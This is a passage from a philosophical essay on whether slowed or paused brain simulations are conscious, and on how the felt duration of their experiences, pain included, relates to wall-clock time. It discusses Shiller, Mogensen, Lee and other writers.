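R is the resistance and C is the capacitance, a measure of how much charge the capacitor holds at a given voltage. Their product is the time the voltage takes to fall by about 63 per cent. With a resistance of one million ohms and a capacitance of 10 nanofarads, this time is 10 ms, the same as in the simulated neuron described earlier. A capacitance 1,000 times larger would make it 10 seconds, and one 1,000 times smaller would make it 10 microseconds. The voltage changes continuously in all three circuits.

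Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons, also show that continuity doesn't determine a device's speed. Researchers in Heidelberg have built analogue chips called BrainScaleS, whose artificial neurons run about 1,000 times faster than living ones. Other analogue chips run at about the brain's pace, and SpiNNaker, which is digital, can too.

Van Gelder and Port's preferred kind of equation allows for slow copies too. Suppose a system's state, x, changes according to this rule, in which u is the input from its surroundings:

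dx/dt = f(x, u(t))

A copy that runs k times slower has a state, y, that follows this rule:

dy/dt = f(y, u(t/k)) ÷ k

The copy then goes through the same states as the original, so that y(t) = x(t/k). With k = 1,000, the copy takes 1,000 seconds to reach the state that the original reaches in one. The input must also slow down, from u(t) to u(t/k), so the simulated man can catch a simulated ball but not a real one.

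If consciousness requires analogue processing, a digital simulation can't be conscious at any speed. Campero and colleagues mention a proof by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards that digital computers can't compute the solutions to some differential equations. Nobody knows whether brains solve such equations, or whether consciousness would depend on it.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that consciousness depends on chaotic interactions between the brain, the body and the environment, which a digital computer can only approximate. In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow quickly, so a simulated brain would soon diverge from the brain it copied. But a fast run and a slow run of the same program make identical rounding errors, so they wouldn't diverge from each other.

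A simulation with shorter time steps follows the brain's continuous changes more closely but runs more slowly, so someone who cares about continuity might prefer the slower of two simulations.

Analogue devices are harder to slow down than digital ones, because their behaviour depends more closely on their materials. Seth recalls experiments by Adrian Thompson, who used a process modelled on evolution to configure computer chips. Some of the chips depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to solve this by evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures.

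Engineers can slow down a digital brain simulation by making the computer wait between steps, but they would have to redesign the circuits of an analogue one. If stray currents still leaked at their old speed, they could upset the balance between processes, much as cooling does in a living brain. But if the engineers slowed everything equally, the slow device would be just as continuous as the fast one. Someone who thinks consciousness requires continuous processes would need another reason to deny that the slow device was conscious.

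## What happens to experience between steps, and how long does it last?

Nothing in a simulated brain changes while the computer waits between steps, so it is hard to say whether the simulated person is experiencing anything then. The answer affects how long a pain lasts in a slowed simulation, and perhaps how bad it is.

### A pause of 1,000 years

Suppose a simulated woman takes a sip of coffee, and her brain needs 100 ms of simulated time to produce the taste. After 50 ms the engineers stop the computer, and their descendants restart it 1,000 years later. According to the argument from the update rule, she will finish her sip without noticing the pause. Derek Shiller, whom Campero and colleagues quote, raises the puzzle of what happens to experience during such a pause.

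If the experience stretches across the gaps between steps, she tastes coffee for 1,000 years, and a slowed mind is conscious at every moment of real time, even while the computer is paused. But a paused computer only stores numbers. If the engineers copied those numbers to a disk, put the disk in a cupboard and dismantled the computer, she would still have to be tasting coffee.

Suppose also that a fire destroys the disk in year 600. If a stored state is part of an experience only when somebody later restarts it, then whether she was tasting coffee in year 500 depended on a fire that hadn't happened yet. If no restart is necessary, then the stored numbers are enough for an experience, and it is unclear why anyone would need to run the program.

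Perhaps her experience stops when the computer stops and resumes when it restarts. This would be like a general anaesthetic, except that she wouldn't wake up groggy or find that the clock had jumped. A functionalist who thinks that experience depends on one state leading to another could accept this, because no new state arises during the pause. Whether she "remains" conscious then depends on which clock is used. Her experience has no break in it by the clock on her kitchen wall, but she is unconscious for 1,000 years by the clock in the laboratory.

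The taste itself is the difficult case, because the pause came in the middle of it. In *Subjective Duration*, Lee (2013) suggests that each basic unit of experience comes from a brain process that takes some time, and that shorter stages of the process may be too brief to produce any experience. If so, the woman has a single taste, and the process that produces it includes a 1,000-year pause. Other events include pauses too. A chess game played by post is one game, even though it lasts months and on most days neither player moves a piece.

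Shiller's example of a computer that ticks once every thousand years suggests a third answer, that experience comes in bursts. A slowed mind would then be conscious for only a tiny fraction of the time. Each burst would contain one change of state, which is far too little for the taste of coffee. So anyone who holds this view must also say that the taste belongs to a long series of bursts, as the chess game belongs to a long series of moves.

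A computer might use the waits between one mind's steps to run another mind. Campero and colleagues report that Shiller asks whether interleaving separate computations in this way would make the experiences merge, take turns or become incoherent. Neither person could report any merging, because neither program's numbers affect the other's. If experience continues through the waits, both people are conscious in the same machine all the time, whereas if it comes in bursts, they are conscious in turn.

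### What a slower processor clock changes

A processor's clock is a regular electrical signal that triggers the circuits to move to their next state. Lowering the clock rate mainly lengthens the wait between signals and has little effect on how fast the circuits switch when a signal arrives.

Suppose the circuits take 1 nanosecond, a billionth of a second, to switch. At a billion ticks per second, each change immediately follows the last. At one tick per second, the circuits change for 1 nanosecond and then hold their state for the rest of the second, so they are changing for about a billionth of the time.

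If each step of a brain simulation covers 0.1 ms of simulated time and takes a million ticks, one simulated second takes 10 billion ticks. That is 10 seconds on the fast clock and about 317 years on the slow one, which is the pace in the middle of Hanson's estimate for the slowest emulations. But the circuits spend a total of 10 seconds switching in both runs.

Every change in this computer is as quick as before, which makes it harder to say why a slow mind couldn't be conscious. People who doubt that one could be may be picturing sluggish processes, like those in a cold brain. Unlike the computer, Dyson's slow creatures do everything more slowly, without waits. If waiting ends consciousness, such a creature might be conscious at a pace at which a computer would not be.

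Fast computers wait too, usually for data from memory. A critic who objects to waits must therefore also reject full-speed simulations, or say how long is too long. That limit would be another fixed length of time that needs an explanation, like the 100 ms in the invented law.

Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, gives a different reason to worry about what happens between steps. Neurons act on one another directly by releasing chemicals, whereas the numbers in an artificial neural network are stored in memory until a processor loads them, changes them and writes them back. The parts of a conscious system may have to bring about their own changes, and they may also have to consist of the same material from one moment to the next.

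To make this plausible, Shiller imagines a machine that takes in a frozen human brain, works out what state it would have reached a moment later, and builds a new frozen brain in that state from fresh atoms. If the machine repeats this with each new brain, the series goes through the same states as a living brain. His intuition is that the series would not be conscious. He also doubts that a yearly atlas of a single brain would contain a mind, even if the publisher worked out every neuron's state from the previous edition.

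Anyone who accepts Marchal's assumptions about teleporters will probably disagree with Shiller, because the machine does to a brain at every moment what Marchal's booth does to a traveller once. Shiller admits that it is unclear why we should trust our intuitions about such cases. But even if he is right, his objection applies at any speed. The brains would still be frozen if the machine produced a million per second, and a computer's memory is as passive at a billion ticks per second as at one. The remedies he discusses are changes to the hardware, such as reserving a fixed region of memory for each part of a network.

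### Do people have gaps in their experience?

Gaps in a simulated person's experience would seem less strange if ordinary human experience had them too. Some researchers think we perceive the world in separate frames, like those of a film. One reason is that people watching a spinning disc in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards. Wheels appear to do this in films because they make just under a full turn between frames.

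Mogensen describes a more precise experiment by Michael Herzog and colleagues, published in 2020. They showed people a stream of vertical lines containing small sideways offsets. Two opposite offsets cancelled out in what people saw if they came within 450 ms of each other. With three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 ms, the first two cancelled but the third was not combined with them, although it came only 160 ms after the second.

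If the brain continually combined whatever had arrived in the last 450 ms, the second and third offsets should have affected each other. The result makes more sense if the brain gathers information in separate windows of about 450 ms, and one window closed between the second and third offsets. The wider evidence for separate windows is disputed, and Mogensen cites a critical review by White, who finds it unpersuasive.

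Even if perception does work this way, the experiment shows only that the content of experience changes in jumps, not that experience stops between them. Mogensen compares the mind to a liquid crystal display, which holds each image until the next one replaces it. A traditional film projector instead leaves the screen briefly dark between images, because its shutter blocks the light while the film moves. Herzog and colleagues wrote as if there were gaps between conscious perceptions, but Mogensen replies that their evidence doesn't support this.

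These frames are much longer than a simulation's steps. At 0.1 ms per step, a 450 ms window takes 4,500 steps. At a slowdown factor of 1,000, the window would last 7.5 minutes of wall-clock time, and three offsets on a simulated screen would appear at 0, 330 and 490 seconds. The simulated viewer would report the same thing as the human volunteers did.

Computer memory, like a display, holds its contents between updates. But a display has to stay lit to hold its image, and the brain's neurons stay active throughout a 450 ms window, while a paused simulation has no activity of this kind. The research on perception therefore doesn't tell us whether an experience could last through a pause, or whether ordinary consciousness already has gaps.

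### How long does a slowed experience feel?

Felt duration, or how long an experience seems to last to whoever has it, is different from a belief about how long it lasted. Mogensen imagines someone who is in pain for six minutes but always believes it was no more than five. The mistake doesn't make the pain any better. He also cites experiments with sounds of up to half a minute, in which people's reports that time was passing quickly or slowly were unrelated to their estimates of how long the sound lasted.

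Time can seem to slow down in an emergency. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. According to the philosopher Ian Phillips, whose view Mogensen describes, this happens because our thoughts speed up in danger, and an event feels long when an unusual amount of mental activity accompanies it.

If the simulated woman normally has one thought per second, she has 180 thoughts while a kettle takes three minutes to boil. When her program updates her only once for every ten updates of her room, she has just 18, so on Phillips's theory the wait feels short. If the whole simulation slows down instead, she still has 180 thoughts before the kettle boils, however much it slows.

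In Carla Merino-Rajme's theory, how long an event feels depends on the number of frames of experience, not the number of thoughts. Each frame feels like one unit of time, so an event feels longer if perceiving it takes more frames. If the frames are Herzog's 450 ms windows, a simulated minute contains about 133 of them, regardless of how fast the simulation runs.

Lee denies that a stretch of experience has a felt length of its own. If it did, an illusion that made time seem longer should do so for all the senses at once. A sound that differs from the others in a series seems to last longer than they do, but it doesn't make a light seem to flicker more slowly. We also can't measure felt duration by how much information reaches the mind. Hearing picks up finer differences in time than sight, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in hearing. Closing your eyes removes a great deal of information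 without making time seem to speed up.

Lee argues, against Phillips, that mental activity alone doesn't involve any experience of duration. A brain could use its thoughts to estimate time, much as a prisoner might track the days by counting meals. But a mind with plenty of thoughts and no way to count them would have no sense of how long anything took.

Merino-Rajme's theory, published the year after Lee's draft, partly avoids this objection because she thinks we form a rough impression of the number of frames. Mogensen finds it more natural to think we are unaware of the frames, but suggests that their number might still determine felt duration. Lee's objection seems to apply fully to that version.

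On Lee's own view, a pain has a felt duration only in the sense that it seems long or short to the sufferer in retrospect. In a simulation, that impression depends on the stored state, which is the same in a fast run and a slow one. These philosophers disagree about what felt duration is, but their theories all therefore imply that slowing the whole simulation would not change it, provided the simulated person is conscious.

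### Is a slowed pain worse?

Suppose a simulated man has a headache for ten simulated minutes at a slowdown factor of 1,000. The headache feels ten minutes long to him but takes almost seven days of real time. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that subjective duration is what counts when the length of an experience matters morally. If they are right, the man's headache is no worse than it would be at full speed.

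Lee gives an example that makes this view attractive. You have to choose between two sessions of equally intense pain, each an hour long by the clock. In one of them, your brain will run twice as fast, so the hour will feel like two. Intuitively, the other session is the better choice. Lee thinks this preference assumes that experiences have the kind of felt length he rejects, so it may need revising.

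Mogensen argues that nobody has explained why felt duration should matter in itself. If Phillips is right, a pain feels longer because the sufferer's thoughts have sped up relative to events, but it is hard to see why that alone should make the pain worse. Counting frames would not work for a mind whose experience was continuous. It would have no separate frames to count, yet eight hours of pain would surely be worse for it than one second.

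The number of frames would matter if each one were a flash of pain in a longer stretch of unconsciousness. Suppose a flash lasts x milliseconds and the gap after it lasts y. A higher frame rate could fill the gaps with more flashes, but by Mogensen's calculation it could multiply the pain in a given period by at most:

1 + y/x

If the flashes and gaps each last 50 ms, the pain could at most double. Even then, it would be worse because it filled more clock time, so the increase wouldn't show that felt duration matters in itself.

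The best-known argument for felt duration is a thought experiment in which the same mind runs at different speeds. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes record all activity in the nervous system of a woman called Simone from birth to death. People then use the recordings to simulate her life several times, with one run taking less than an hour and another taking decades. He assumes for the sake of argument that every copy is conscious and has the same experiences as Simone. Since no copy could tell which run she was in, many people conclude that the pleasures and pains in each life must add up to the same amount, however long the run takes.

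Mogensen replies that experiences can be indistinguishable without being equally good or bad. As noted earlier, comparing two runs requires some way of matching their moments. A defender of felt duration could say that two experiences are indistinguishable if there is any way of matching them that makes every pair of moments feel the same. To test this, Mogensen imagines a mind that feels a constant pain for exactly one second and remembers only the last few milliseconds. He compares this with the same mind feeling the same pain for two seconds, and matches the moments by this rule:

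f(t) = 2t

The moment 0.3 seconds into the short pain, for example, is paired with the moment 0.6 seconds into the long one. The pain feels the same at both moments, as it does in every other pair, so the two pains count as indistinguishable. But the long pain is surely worse, because it lasts twice as long.

Lee had already matched a five-minute pain with a fifteen-minute one in this way, using 3t instead of 2t. He concluded, more radically, that if clock time makes no difference to what an experience is like, the two pains don't differ in themselves, and we may have to rethink why we prefer the shorter one. He concedes that this conflicts with common sense.

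Mogensen's example counts against the general principle about indistinguishable pains, but it doesn't settle what happens in a slow run. With steps of 0.1 ms, a two-second pain at normal speed takes 20,000 steps. A pain that lasts one second in simulated time, run at a slowdown factor of 2, also lasts two seconds in real time but takes only 10,000 steps. Someone could hold that the first pain is worse because it involves twice as much processing. They would have to explain why processing is the right measure, and how to apply it to a mind that changes continuously, without steps to count.

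People also argue that Simone's runs must be equally good for her because they carry out the same computation. Mogensen answers that the standard model of computation leaves out time, and that this omission doesn't show that time makes no difference to experience.

Critics of Mogensen's view reply that the argument doesn't need computation. If two living brains went through the same physical events, one of them twice as fast in every respect, it seems implausible that the slower brain's pains would be worse merely because they take longer. Mogensen could object that this, too, leaves time out of the description of the mind. But the critics can ask what the description fails to explain, since both people say, do and remember the same things. Neither person could therefore ever report any extra badness, though this doesn't prove that the pains are equally bad.

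Another criticism is that a lower clock rate only adds waits between steps. If a simulated person feels nothing during the waits, the slow run would contain no extra pain, even by the laboratory clock. Mogensen acknowledges in a note that someone who thinks experience comes in brief flashes might reject his assumption that Simone's pleasures and pains fill different amounts of time in different runs.

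The table shows what these views imply about one simulated second of pain on the computer described earlier, with its clock at either a billion ticks per second or one tick per second.

| View | Amount of pain, fast clock | Amount of pain, slow clock |
|---|---|---|
| Experience stretches over waits, and wall time counts | 10 seconds | 317 years |
| Experience occurs only while circuits switch, and wall time counts | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
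| Felt duration counts | 1 second | 1 second |

The first view has strange consequences. If an engineer paused the computer for two weeks just after a simulated child stubbed a toe, the child would suffer two weeks of pain. Pausing it during a moment of joy would be an equally easy way to do good. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to deny either that experience continues through a pause or that wall time is the right measure of how long it lasts.

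Dyson's creatures run without pauses, so denying that experience stretches between steps doesn't settle how long their experiences last. If one of them ran 1,000 times slower than a human, a headache that felt ten minutes long would last almost seven days without a break. Measured by clock time, the creature would suffer 1,000 times as much as a human with a ten-minute headache, even though the headache would feel no longer to it.

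Speed can also affect how well a slowed person's life goes for reasons unrelated to how long experiences last. Suppose the man with the headache has a daughter in the real world and wants to watch her grow up. At a slowdown factor of 1,000, her first 18 years would pass in less than a week for him.
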